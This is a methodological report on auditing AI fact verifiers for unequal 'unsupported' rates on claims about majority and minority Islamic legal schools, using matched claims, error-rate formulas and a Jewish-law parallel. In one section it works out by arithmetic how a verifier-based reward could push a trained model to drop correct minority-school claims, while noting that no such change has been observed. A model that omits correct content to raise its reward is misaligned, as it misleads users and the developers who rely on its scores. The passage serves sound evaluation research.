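# Auditing Fact Verifiers for Unequal "Unsupported" Rates on Majority and Minority Positions

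## What "unsupported" means and what an audit compares

An automated fact verifier is a program that judges whether a body of text supports a claim. Developers use verifiers to check the long answers that language models write, to rank the models, and to train them. Every verifier accepts some claims that the evidence does not support and rejects some that it does. The audit described here concerns the second kind of mistake, and tests whether correct claims about a group with few followers, or few digitised texts, are marked "unsupported" more often than equally correct claims about a larger group.

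This report uses Islamic law as its main example. Sunni jurists follow four large schools (*madhhabs*), the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each school has its own manuals, which usually record where the schools disagree. An auditor can therefore write a claim about each school, ask qualified readers whether it is right, and see how a verifier labels it. No published audit of exactly this kind appears to exist, so the evidence has to come from related studies, and it matters whether each study tested a verifier or something else.

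### From an answer to a verdict

Most verifiers first split a language model's answer into atomic claims, short statements that can each be right or wrong on their own. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, established this approach and reports the fraction of an answer's atomic facts that a reliable source supports. SAFE and VeriScore followed in 2024. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) treats all three as one paradigm, in which a language model judges each claim against documents from a retriever or a web search. A newer design, *EAVer* (2026), uses a single trained agent for the whole process. The agent groups claims, decides when to search and reuses evidence it has already found, but it still gives a verdict on every claim.

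Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning before any search begins. For example, a careless split turns "Malikis, unlike Shafi'is, hold that this prayer is not prescribed" into "This prayer is not prescribed". This removes the attribution to the Maliki school, so the verifier checks a different claim.

The next step is retrieval. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is easy to follow, though it starts from ready-made claims. One search method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Another converts the claim and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's, so it can find a match that uses different words. A hybrid method merges the two rankings. Each search returns at most 40 candidates. A selection step then cuts these to a packet of at most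 eight passages, each no longer than 2,400 characters, and the judge receives no other evidence.

The judge is a language model. It reads the claim and the packet and picks one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. For each passage, it also records which way the evidence points and a confidence level. It then estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers.

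In this system the judge's verdict is not yet final, because the program then applies four rules to it:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge itself read as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the judge read some passages as favourable and others as hostile, only "conflicting evidence" will pass.
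- If the claim contains a reporting phrase such as "said", "wrote" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who made the statement and when.

A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information", even if the judge was right. The last two rules could matter a lot for claims about schools of law. "According to the Maliki school, the prayer is not prescribed" would trigger the extra check, while "The Maliki school holds that the prayer is not prescribed" might not, although the two mean the same. And when a page sets out both sides of a legal dispute, the judge may draw passages from it that seem to conflict.

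Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, reduce the verdict to a binary function. For a claim *c* and a passage *p*, the verifier returns *v*(*c*, *p*) = 1 if it judges that *p* supports *c*, and 0, meaning "unsupported", if not. This report follows the same convention, so any verdict other than "supported" counts as unsupported. The category therefore combines verdicts that can have very different causes. For a correct claim, "not enough information" suggests that the search found too little evidence or the judge was cautious, while "refuted" suggests that the judge mistook one school's ruling for another's, or read a report about a school as a statement of the law. An auditor who adds the two for a headline figure should still keep the separate counts.

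### When the verdict becomes a score

A stray "unsupported" on one sentence would be a small matter if a person read it and moved on. Often no person does. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the formula for a reward built on VeriScore, which developers use to train a model by trial and error:

reward = (claims in the answer that the verifier marks supported) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

Suppose an answer makes four correct claims, one for each school's view on some question. If the verifier rejects only the Maliki claim, the reward is 3/4, but it rises to 3/3 if the model leaves that claim out. Training on this fraction favours the answer that omits the Maliki view. The full reward adds terms for detail and relevance, to stop models from shrinking their answers to a few safe statements, but the detail term depends on the number of *supported* claims, so the rejected claim doesn't increase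 that term either.

For a second reward in the same paper, the verifier checks only whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. An answer loses nothing for a correct claim that the search fails to find, but it can lose the whole reward if the verifier misreads a correct claim as contradicted. So the harm from "unsupported" verdicts on a small school of thought would depend on whether they come from failed searches or from misread contradictions.

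Some developers keep the verifier out of training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes existing methods as too slow for rewards computed in real time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that needs no retrieval, but its final evaluation still includes the share of claims that retrieval-based verification supports, so an uneven verifier would still distort the reported score. So far, the incentive to drop a small school of thought has been shown only by arithmetic, and no resulting change has been observed in any model.

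### The funeral prayer for an absent person

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, built FiqhQA, a set of questions on Islamic rulings with a separate reference answer for each of the four schools. One item concerns the funeral prayer for a person whose body is elsewhere. All four schools accept that when the Negus, the king of Abyssinia, died, Muhammad announced the death to his companions, lined them up in rows and led the funeral prayer for him. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet and that the prayer is not prescribed for anyone else. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it is prescribed, and that anyone who calls it a privilege must bring evidence.

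The schools' own books confirm this. Husam al-Din Affana (عفانة, 1996), in *صلاة الغائب* ("The Prayer for the Absent"), traced each position to the manuals. Under the Hanafi *al-Durr al-Mukhtar*, the body must be present, so a prayer for an absent person is not valid. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi writes of prayer over every dead Muslim "who is present". Affana reports the opposite ruling as the one the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools rely on.

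Views also vary within each school. Ibn Habib, a Maliki, sided with those who allow the prayer, and Malikis disagree on whether it is forbidden or merely disliked. According to one report, Ahmad ibn Hanbal, after whom the Hanbali school is named, rejected it. "Prescribed" also covers more than one grade. SeekersGuidance's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?* lists the prayer as permitted in the Hanbali school and recommended in the Shafi'i. An auditor can safely write "the Maliki school holds that the prayer is not prescribed." The claim "the Maliki school forbids the prayer" is harder to defend, and "all Maliki jurists reject the prayer" is wrong.

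Now compare two sentences:

- *Attributed claim:* The Maliki school holds that the funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed.
- *Bare claim:* The funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed.

A single web page can support the first and contradict the second. IslamQA's *Can You Offer The Funeral Prayer in Absentia?* reports that Hanafis and Malikis consider the prayer a privilege of the Prophet, then concludes that it is prescribed, though preferably only in certain cases. *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484*, published by the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia during the COVID-19 restrictions, quotes a Maliki authority against the prayer and a Shafi'i authority for it, and adopts the Shafi'i ruling.

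A gap could arise, for example, if a verifier tended to drop attributions such as "the Maliki school holds that" and check only the ruling itself. On the IslamQA page, it would wrongly reject the Hanafi and Maliki claims. It would make the same mistake on the Shafi'i and Hanbali claims but still accept them, because the writers endorse that ruling. On a collection of Hanafi pages, it would instead wrongly reject the Shafi'i and Hanbali claims. The error rates would then depend on whose conclusions the collection mostly contains, even if the verifier had no preference for any school.

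The page also shows that "majority" can mean different things. IslamQA attributes the view in favour of the prayer to "the majority of scholars", but the four schools split evenly, and the Hanafi school, which Atif and colleagues think has the most material on the web, is on the other side. An auditor therefore has to decide which groups count as the majority and minority before looking at any verdict.

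The FiqhQA text in this item follows a passage by Shaykh al-Bassam, quoted on IslamQA, almost clause for clause. A verifier with that page in its collection could confirm all four attributed claims largely by matching words, so the example, though good for explaining the distinction, is probably not a hard test.

### Should a verifier doubt minority views more?

A critic might argue that a fact verifier should treat majority and minority positions unequally. In most fields, a view that few qualified people hold is less likely to be right, so a verifier should require more evidence before accepting it. On this view, a higher rejection rate for minority positions reflects good judgement, and it is a mistake for an audit to count it as a fault.

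The critic has a point about bare claims, or at least the auditor has no easy answer. Scholars disagree about whether the absentee prayer is prescribed. Affana allows it only where nobody has prayed over the dead person, the Malaysian office allows it more widely, and a Hanafi reader would mark both wrong. Without a label that qualified readers from all the schools would accept, the auditor can't score the verifier.

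An attributed claim avoids the problem because it concerns only what the school holds. The number of Malikis is not evidence of what Maliki manuals contain. A reader can think the Malikis entirely mistaken about the Negus and still confirm that this is their position. Checking an attributed claim is also the narrower task that verifiers are built for. Goo and colleagues tested their verifier on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions labeled by whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. Its agreement with the labels was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.02 on 843 items, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They call this the intended result because their verifier checks whether a passage supports a claim, not whether a conclusion is correct.

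Part of the objection still applies to attributed claims. If outsiders describe a small school inaccurately more often than a large one, then a claim about the small school that rests on a single outsider's web page deserves extra doubt. That doubt is about the quality of the source, so a passage from the school's own manual should remove it. If a verifier still rejects the claim when given the manual, source quality doesn't justify the rejection.

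### Two standards of correctness

Whether a verdict is correct depends on which texts you check it against. One standard is whether the texts that the verifier can search support the claim, and the other is whether the school's authoritative texts do. A claim can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose the verifier's whole collection is the Malaysian page. For the Shafi'i school, the page quotes al-Nawawi stating that "our madhhab" allows the prayer and that the school has no disagreement on the point. That settles the claim "the Shafi'i school permits the prayer". For the other side, it quotes Ibn Battal, a leading Maliki, who argues that the prayer was for the Negus alone. This is one jurist's opinion, so a careful judge could fairly answer "not enough information" on what the Maliki *school* holds. That answer is right given the texts the verifier can search, but wrong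 according to the manuals that Affana cites. The Shafi'i claim therefore passes and the Maliki claim fails, even though the judge has made no mistake.

A rough summary in a source is enough to cause the reverse case. Mathabah's *Funeral Prayer in Absentia* gives the Hanafi and Maliki position as "not legislated and not permitted". A verifier given that sentence would reasonably mark "the Maliki school forbids the prayer" as supported. But IslamOnline's *صلاة الغائب قبل صلاة الجنازة* ("The Absentee Prayer before the Funeral Prayer"), citing the Maliki commentator al-Dasuqi, calls the prayer disliked, and Affana found both opinions within the school.

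An audit by the first standard measures how well the verifier finds and reads the sources in its collection. An audit by the second also detects gaps in the collection, which a person asking about Maliki law will encounter. An engineer needs both figures to decide whether to repair the verifier or add sources.

Both standards depend on human readers, who may know one school better than another. Atif and colleagues say that they know the Hanafi school best and that they corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. Their answers for the other schools may therefore contain more uncorrected mistakes. If a reference answer about the Malikis is wrong and the verifier rightly rejects it, the audit will count this as a verifier error, and the apparent gap will grow.

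### The error rates

Each claim in the audit carries a reference label from qualified readers, *y*, which is 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported", and a verdict from the verifier, *v*, with the same two values. For a group of claims *g*, writing P for the share of claims:

False-negative rate: FNR(*g*) = P(*v* = 0 given *y* = 1, in group *g*)

Specificity: Spec(*g*) = P(*v* = 0 given *y* = 0, in group *g*)

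Gap = FNR(minority) − FNR(majority)

If readers confirm 200 claims about a majority school and 200 about a minority school, and the verifier rejects 20 of the first and 50 of the second, its false-negative rates are 10% and 25%, a gap of 15 percentage points. An audit must also report specificity, because a useless verifier that marks everything "supported" has a false-negative rate of zero for every group and therefore no gap.

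It is tempting to skip the human labels and simply compare how often each group's claims come back unsupported. That comparison misleads. If π is the share of a group's claims that are in fact supported, then

unsupported rate = π × FNR + (1 − π) × Spec

Suppose a verifier has a false-negative rate of 10% and a specificity of 90% for both groups. If 80% of the majority-school claims are right but only 50% of the minority-school claims are, the unsupported rates are 26% and 50%. The gap in error rates is zero, so the whole difference in unsupported rates comes from how often the writer of the claims was right. Such a difference is to be expected when the writer is a language model that knows one school better than another.

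The names of these errors vary by field. Here "supported" is the positive class, so a correct claim that the verifier rejects is a false negative. Researchers who build misinformation detectors often make "false" the positive class because they want to find falsehoods, so they call the same error a false positive.

| Event or rate | Name when "supported" is positive | Name when "false" is positive |
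|---|---|---|
| Correct claim marked unsupported | False negative | False positive |
| Wrong claim marked supported | False positive | False negative |
| Share of correct claims marked supported | Recall | Specificity |
| Share of wrong claims marked unsupported | Specificity | Recall |

One paper can use both conventions. Goo and colleagues report recall on the supported class, as this report does, but they also report a "catch rate" for unsupported citations, which is specificity in this report's terms. They call a verifier's rejection of a correct claim a "false rejection", which means the same thing under either convention.

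## Building matched claims from dominant and minority schools

An auditor can attribute a gap in "unsupported" rates to the school only if the two sets of claims are otherwise alike. Claims about the Maliki school of Islamic law, for example, might be marked unsupported more often because they are longer or concern obscure rituals. To rule this out, the auditor writes matched pairs of claims that name different schools but are alike in everything that should affect the verdict. The method comes from research on discrimination in hiring and housing, and critics have argued about its limits since the 1960s.

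### Paired tests of employers

*Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) traces the method to British sociologists. In 1968 Daniel reported tests in which matched actors of different races applied for the same jobs and homes. A year later Jowell and Prescott-Clarke sent written applications instead. Employers would have noticed identical letters, so the researchers used different letters that had to be equally good and swapped them between the groups. Auditing a verifier is easier because the auditor can submit the same sentence twice with only the name changed. Each claim needs to be submitted separately, since a verifier that reuses evidence, as EAVer does, could otherwise carry passages over from one claim to the next.

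Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés typically White names and the other half typically African-American names. Résumés with White names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African-American names got one for about every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference.

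A name can carry more than one signal, though, so swapping it shows that the name matters without showing which of its associations made the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that few people read as African-American. They found little relationship between callbacks and the education of the mothers who chose each name. But later work by Gaddis, which Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple* describes, suggests that people are less likely to read a name as Black if highly educated Black parents tend to choose it. "Maliki" may also steer a search towards North and West Africa, and towards pages in French.

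Riach and Rich ask researchers to publish four counts for their pairs: both accepted, both rejected, only the majority applicant accepted, and only the minority applicant accepted. Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) gives these counts for three American cities. In Chicago, only the White tester got the job in 19 of 197 paired applications, and only the Black tester in 9. In Denver the figures were 7 and 12 out of 145, an apparent reversal, but 10 of those 12 came from a single pair of testers. A verifier audit that takes many claims from one topic has the same weakness, because one oddly worded manual could produce most of the gap.

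### What matching leaves out

Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a harder problem in 1993. Applicants who look equal on paper still differ in ways nobody has matched. Even if those differences average out to zero in both groups, they may vary more in one group than the other, which alone can create or hide a gap.

The argument carries over to a verifier that scores each claim and accepts it if the score reaches a cutoff *c*. Write the score as *q* + *u* − *d*. Here *q* covers everything the auditor has matched, and *u* covers everything else, such as how plainly the manuals state the ruling. The last term, *d*, is any penalty that the verifier applies because of the school's name. If *u* follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

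FNR = Φ((*c* − *q* + *d*) ÷ σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Now suppose there is no penalty, so *d* = 0, but σ is 1 for the majority school and 1.5 for the minority school. Heckman uses the same values in a hiring example. The larger σ is plausible for a small school if the web covers its famous rulings well and the rest hardly at all.

| Claims in the audit | *c* − *q* | Majority FNR | Minority FNR | Gap (percentage points) |
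|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Borderline | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Hard | +1 | 84% | 75% | −9 |

The verifier applies one rule to both schools, yet the gap changes direction with claim difficulty. A real penalty can also produce no gap. If *d* is 0.5 for the minority school, its false-negative rate on the hard claims rises to 84%, the same as the majority's.

Riach and Rich thought the objection unproven, because Heckman and Siegelman never named a hidden quality that could explain the hiring results. That reply doesn't help much when auditing a verifier, because it is easy to name things that could vary more for a small school, such as how many web pages discuss each ruling.

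*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) offers a better solution by deliberately varying applicant quality. The formula divides *q* by σ, so the group with the larger σ should respond less to an improvement in quality. By comparing the two responses, a researcher can estimate the ratio of the two σs and then estimate *d* separately. This method assumes that quality adds equally to the score in both groups. With several measures of quality, the researcher can partly check this assumption, because each measure's effect should be smaller in the high-σ group by the same ratio.

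Bertrand and Mullainathan happened to have the right data because they had used both stronger and weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names. Neumark estimated that σ was 15% to 37% larger for the African-American names. Those estimates put the penalty for the name at 5 to 9 percentage points, well above the raw gap of about 3. But even with 4,784 résumés, Neumark could not rule out equal σs.

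An audit with a few hundred claims would probably give an even less precise estimate. But with little extra work, it can include easy and hard claims for every school and check whether the gap keeps the same sign. The claims should also cover the range of difficulty found in real users' claims. If a verifier wrongly rejects more of the easy Maliki claims, people who ask about Maliki law are worse off whatever the cause. However, the auditor can't conclude from this that the school's name caused the gap, or that the gap would be the same for harder claims.

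### Four kinds of claim from one dispute

The funeral prayer for an absent person suits a paired test because the schools split evenly, with the Hanafi and Maliki schools on one side and the Shafi'i and Hanbali on the other.

The obvious pair gives each school its own ruling:

- The Maliki school holds that the funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed.
- The Shafi'i school holds that the funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed.

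The two sentences differ in too many ways, although people do ask verifiers to check claims like these. The school's name and the ruling both change, and only the Maliki claim contains "not". A verifier that rejects only the Maliki claim may just be bad at negation. Lahey and Beasley, who advise researchers on résumé studies, warn about the same problem. If every applicant over 50 also has a long employment gap, the result may reflect age, the gap or both.

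Rewording removes part of the problem. If the claims say that the Maliki school holds that this prayer was a privilege of the Prophet, and that the Shafi'i school holds that it was not, the negation moves to the Shafi'i claim. An audit that uses both wordings exposes both schools to negation equally. Some disputes can be stated without negation. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test for language models, includes a question about saying the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'i school considers this a duty of the community, the Hanbali school a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school a recommendation. Even with claims like these, a verifier may find more pages that endorse one ruling than another.

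Rulings that two schools share avoid this. "The Hanafi school holds that the funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed" becomes a Maliki claim when the auditor changes one word. Atif and colleagues' reference answers for these two schools also differ only in the founder's name. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools are another such pair. If the verifier accepts the Hanafi claim and rejects the Maliki one, the school's name caused the difference, though perhaps only by changing which passages the search returned. The auditor can rule out that explanation with a fixed-evidence test, which gives the verifier passages that settle the claim. Here, one passage that attributes the position to both schools would settle both claims.

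Even this pair is imperfect, because the Maliki jurist Ibn Habib allowed the prayer, which may give a careful verifier more reason to hesitate over the Maliki claim. A small school's claim may also be unusually easy to verify when other schools share the ruling, because reference works tend to list agreeing schools in the same sentence. A ruling that only the Malikis hold might produce a larger gap, but pairs built from shared rulings can't test this.

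The audit also needs claims that a verifier should mark as unsupported. For example, "The Hanafi school holds that the funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed" assigns the Shafi'i ruling to the wrong school. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test of what language models know about Islamic law, includes similar errors to see whether models notice them. Fifteen of its questions name the wrong school, for example by describing *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one.

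With these misattributed controls, the dispute yields eight attributed claims, one for each pairing of the four schools with the two rulings, and four of them are correct. The table shows how two imaginary verifiers would label them. The first ignores the school's name and accepts whichever ruling its own documents support, in this case that the prayer is prescribed. The second rejects every claim about the Maliki school and labels the rest correctly.

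| School and ruling in the claim | Reference label | Verifier that ignores the name | Verifier that rejects all Maliki claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi, not prescribed | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Hanafi, prescribed | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Maliki, not prescribed | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Maliki, prescribed | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
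| Shafi'i, not prescribed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Shafi'i, prescribed | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Hanbali, not prescribed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Hanbali, prescribed | Supported | Supported | Supported |

Both verifiers reject the correct Maliki claim and accept the correct Shafi'i one, so an auditor who compared only those two claims would find the same gap in both. The false Maliki claim distinguishes them, because only the verifier that ignores names accepts it. That verifier needs to read attributions, while the other needs to stop treating a particular name as a reason for rejection.

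Bare claims don't count toward the error rates, but they show which ruling the verifier favours when no school is named. If it accepts "the prayer is prescribed" and gives the same verdict whichever school the auditor adds, it is probably ignoring the attribution. Abdelaal and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, with 800 questions that ask for a ruling without naming a school. Each question offers four answers, one correct for each school, so a model with no preference would choose each school's answer about 25% of the time. A verifier's preference could come from the documents it searches or from the judge's training, and a bare claim can't show which.

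### Which school is the minority?

"Minority" most naturally means having fewer followers. By that measure, the Hanafi school usually ranks as the largest of the four Sunni schools and the Hanbali as the smallest. But official standing varies by country. Saudi courts have traditionally followed the Hanbali school, and Morocco officially follows the Maliki school, so a school with few followers worldwide may dominate a country's official websites.

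Ranking the schools by number of digitised texts gives another order. Elmahjub and colleagues took their questions from 10 Hanafi works, 8 Maliki, 6 Hanbali and 5 Shafi'i, a distribution they attribute partly to which works are digitised. By this count, the Hanbali school ranks ahead of the much larger Shafi'i school. The counts are weak evidence of how much of each school's work is digitised, because the team also guaranteed some coverage for every school and tried to avoid works that circulate widely online, which models might have memorised.

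OpenITI, a larger collection of historical texts from the Islamic world, mostly in Arabic, shows how much a school's representation depends on who digitised the texts. According to KITAB's *Bias in the OpenITI corpus*, about 75% of its texts come from three digital collections, each with its own biases of access and selection. One of the three is ShiaOnline, so Shi'i texts have a large source of their own although Shi'is are a minority of Muslims. KITAB's separate history of al-Maktaba al-Shamila, the most important source collection, describes versions that Zaydi and Ibadi groups made to distribute their own books. A verifier that searches only the main Shamila library could miss these books. An auditor who defines "minority" by digitised texts should therefore count the texts in the collection that the verifier searches.

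Fixing one definition of "minority" in advance guards against false alarms. Four schools make six possible pairs. Even if a verifier treats all four alike, an auditor who tests every pair at the usual 5% significance level will get at least one false alarm about 20% of the time. With three definitions to choose from, the auditor could then easily find one that makes the school with the higher "unsupported" rate the minority.

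The definition of "minority" also affects what the auditor should match. Riach and Rich objected when the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, matched its testers on height and weight. They argued that some ethnic groups differ in build, so it is artificial to pair an English tester with a Bengali tester of the same size. Suppose an auditor pairs rulings from the two schools only when the same number of web pages discuss each. If "minority" means having fewer digitised texts, this restriction removes the difference the audit is meant to study. If it means having fewer followers, the restriction is useful, because any remaining gap in "unsupported" rates must have a cause other than the number of web pages.

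An engineer who can add documents would probably group schools by the number of digitised texts, while a regulator concerned about who is harmed might prefer the number of followers. Both should publish the rates for each school separately so that others can regroup them.

### Who decides whether a claim is correct?

It takes training to know whether a school follows a ruling found in a legal manual. In an answer about the schools' reference works, Ali Gomaa, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, says students usually study a short primer under a teacher, then a simple commentary, then the competing opinions and their evidence, and only after that the major works. The books a school relies on also identify which of several recorded opinions it prefers. A reader without this background could easily mistake a rejected opinion for the school's position.

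Existing datasets rely on very few such readers. In IslamicLegalBench, one associate professor of law wrote all 271 original questions and answers. Elmahjub and colleagues did not measure agreement between readers at this stage, reasoning that the answers came directly from authoritative books. For IslamicMMLU, a professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the 4,000 questions on law and approved 207. Two of the three questions the professor rejected outright assigned a ruling to the wrong school. Those two, about 1% of the questions reviewed, had already passed automatic checks for exactly this mistake.

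Atif and colleagues used two readers for each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the readers reached 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic, and researchers generally want at least 0.8. But the readers were judging whether a language model's answer matched the reference answer, so their agreement is not evidence that the reference answer describes the school correctly.

A better procedure would give each claim to two readers trained in the school it names. They would work separately from one shuffled list of correct claims and misattributed controls, and each would cite a passage from a manual that the school relies on. A third reader could settle disagreements. No reader should see the verifier's verdicts or know which school the auditor expects to do worse. Bertrand and Mullainathan raise a similar concern about earlier hiring studies, whose testers learned about employment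 discrimination during training and may have changed how they behaved in interviews.

Readers will sometimes disagree about a claim because authorities within the school disagree. One IslamicLegalBench question contrasts the views of two Hanafi authorities, Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf, on a point of partnership law. The claim therefore has to specify whose view it reports. The funeral-prayer answers in FiqhQA name the founders ("Imam Ahmad considered..."), but in one report Ahmad ibn Hanbal rejects the prayer. "The relied-upon position of the Hanbali school is that the prayer is prescribed" is safer than a claim about Ahmad himself. If the readers can't identify a relied-upon position, the auditor should drop the claim.

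Legal vocabulary causes errors that are harder to notice. Most schools generally use *wajib* and *fard* interchangeably for an obligatory act, but the Hanafi school treats *wajib* as a lower grade of obligation that rests on less certain evidence. For example, Shafi'i and Hanafi books both call it *wajib* to recite the opening chapter of the Qur'an in prayer. Shafi'is consider the prayer invalid without it, while Hanafis allow someone who forgets it to make up for the mistake with extra prostrations at the end. The claims "the Shafi'i school holds that the recitation is *wajib*" and "the Hanafi school holds that the recitation is *wajib*" therefore seem to describe the same ruling when they don't, and translating both as "obligatory" hides the difference. It is better to state the consequence, such as whether the prayer is valid without the recitation.

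It also matters who writes the claims. For FiqhQA, people extracted the rulings from an encyclopedia of Islamic law, GPT-4o turned them into questions and answers and translated them into English, and people checked the results. GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested and the main judge of all six, which Abdelaal and colleagues criticise as circular. Their own method reduces the problem but does not remove it, because they test models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and also used five OpenAI models to help extract, check or correct the rulings. One of those five also generated the questions.

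The greatest danger to a verifier audit is probably a related model that filters the claims. In the earlier example, the verifier wrongly rejected 20 of 200 majority claims and 50 of 200 minority claims, a gap of 15 percentage points. Suppose a model from the same family first discards 60% of the claims that the verifier would have rejected. The verifier would then reject 8 of 188 majority claims and 20 of 170 minority claims, and the gap would fall to 7.5 points even though the verifier hadn't changed. To avoid this, people should write the claims or fill in fixed templates, and only the trained readers should be able to remove a claim.

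### The same design in Jewish law

The *Shulchan Arukh*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law by Joseph Karo, is a convenient source for a similar audit. It is the main authority for many Sephardi Jews, and standard editions include notes by Moses Isserles on where Ashkenazi practice differed. In the section on Passover, Karo permits cooked rice and legumes. Isserles adds that some authorities forbid them and that Ashkenazi Jews follow the stricter custom.

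| Kind of claim | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rival rulings | Karo's code permits cooked rice at Passover; Ashkenazi custom, as Isserles records it, forbids it | Both supported |
| Shared ruling | Sephardi (or Ashkenazi) law requires the matzah for the Passover meal to come from one of five grains | Both supported |
| Misattributed control | Ashkenazi custom, as Isserles records it, permits cooked rice at Passover | Unsupported |
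| Bare claim | Jewish law permits cooked rice at Passover | Not scored |

Some Sephardi communities avoid rice at Passover, and in 2015 the law committee of the Conservative movement, a modern branch of Judaism, allowed Ashkenazi Jews to eat it, so the examples name Karo and Isserles where the two traditions differ. For a claim about Sephardi law in general, a fixed-evidence test would need a second passage explaining that Sephardi Jews usually follow Karo.

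Which tradition counts as the minority is no clearer here than it is for the Sunni schools. Ashkenazi Jews are the larger group worldwide, but Israel gives the two traditions equal official standing, with a chief rabbi for each. In this work, Karo's ruling is the main text and the Ashkenazi custom appears in a note. A verifier that ignored attributions and followed the main text would wrongly reject the Ashkenazi claim, and the gap would disadvantage the larger group.

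## Controlling for claim difficulty and language

Swapping the school's name in a sentence works only for rulings that two schools share. If only the Malikis hold a ruling, the auditor has to compare it with a different claim about another school, which may be easier to check or have its evidence in another language. Either difference can produce a gap in "unsupported" rates even if the verifier treats the schools alike.

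### What makes a claim hard to verify

A claim with many assertions gives a verifier many chances to reject it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its verifier to answer "supported" only when the cited passages establish the whole claim. Suppose a verifier recognises the evidence for any single assertion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will wrongly reject 5% of supported claims with one assertion, but 19% of those with four (1 − 0.95⁴).

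*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorizes the errors of a small verifier with about a billion parameters. The verifier mishandled negations and dates, failed to combine facts from separate sentences, and rejected claims when most of their parts had support but some lacked explicit evidence. It also accepted some unsupported claims because they shared words with the document. A verifier that relies on shared words will probably accept a correct claim that repeats its source more readily than an equally correct paraphrase.

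Exceptions cause a related problem. Affana allows the funeral prayer for an absent person only if nobody has prayed over the body. A passage that states the permission without the condition supports part of that claim but seems to contradict the rest.

Some claims also require an inference. To confirm the Maliki ruling from al-Qarafi's remark about prayer over every dead Muslim "who is present", a verifier has to infer that "who is present" excludes absent people and that al-Qarafi is stating the school's position. It needs neither step if it finds a web page that states the ruling outright. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* make such inferences harder because the verifier must quote evidence for each step and may not fill a gap from memory.

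### How difficulty creates a false gap

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of easy claims and 40% of hard claims, regardless of school. The audit has 400 correct claims about each school, but most of the majority school's claims are easy and most of the minority school's are hard.

| Difficulty | Majority claims wrongly rejected | Minority claims wrongly rejected | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
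| Easy | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Hard | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0 |
| All | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | +15 |

The 15-point gap comes entirely from the mix of claims.

Exam designers have long dealt with this problem. If two groups of students do unequally well on a question, the question may be unfair, or one group may know the subject better. Designers therefore compare students of similar ability from each group. If their results still differ, the question shows *differential item functioning*.

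A common test for it is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the comparisons from all levels into one number. For a verifier audit, take each difficulty level *k* and count the correct claims: *a* for majority claims accepted, *b* for majority claims rejected, *c* for minority claims accepted, *d* for minority claims rejected, and *n* for all four together. Then

OR = Σ(*a*ₖ*d*ₖ ÷ *n*ₖ) ÷ Σ(*b*ₖ*c*ₖ ÷ *n*ₖ)

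A value of 1 means that, at equal difficulty, claims about both schools have the same odds of rejection (rejections divided by acceptances). A value above 1 means that the odds are worse for the minority school. In the example,

OR = (270 × 10 ÷ 400 + 60 × 120 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 × 90 ÷ 400 + 40 × 180 ÷ 400) = 24.75 ÷ 24.75 = 1

Without the split by difficulty, the odds ratio would be (330 × 130) ÷ (70 × 270), or about 2.3. If the verifier instead rejected half of the hard minority claims, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would rise to 1.34, showing a real difference.

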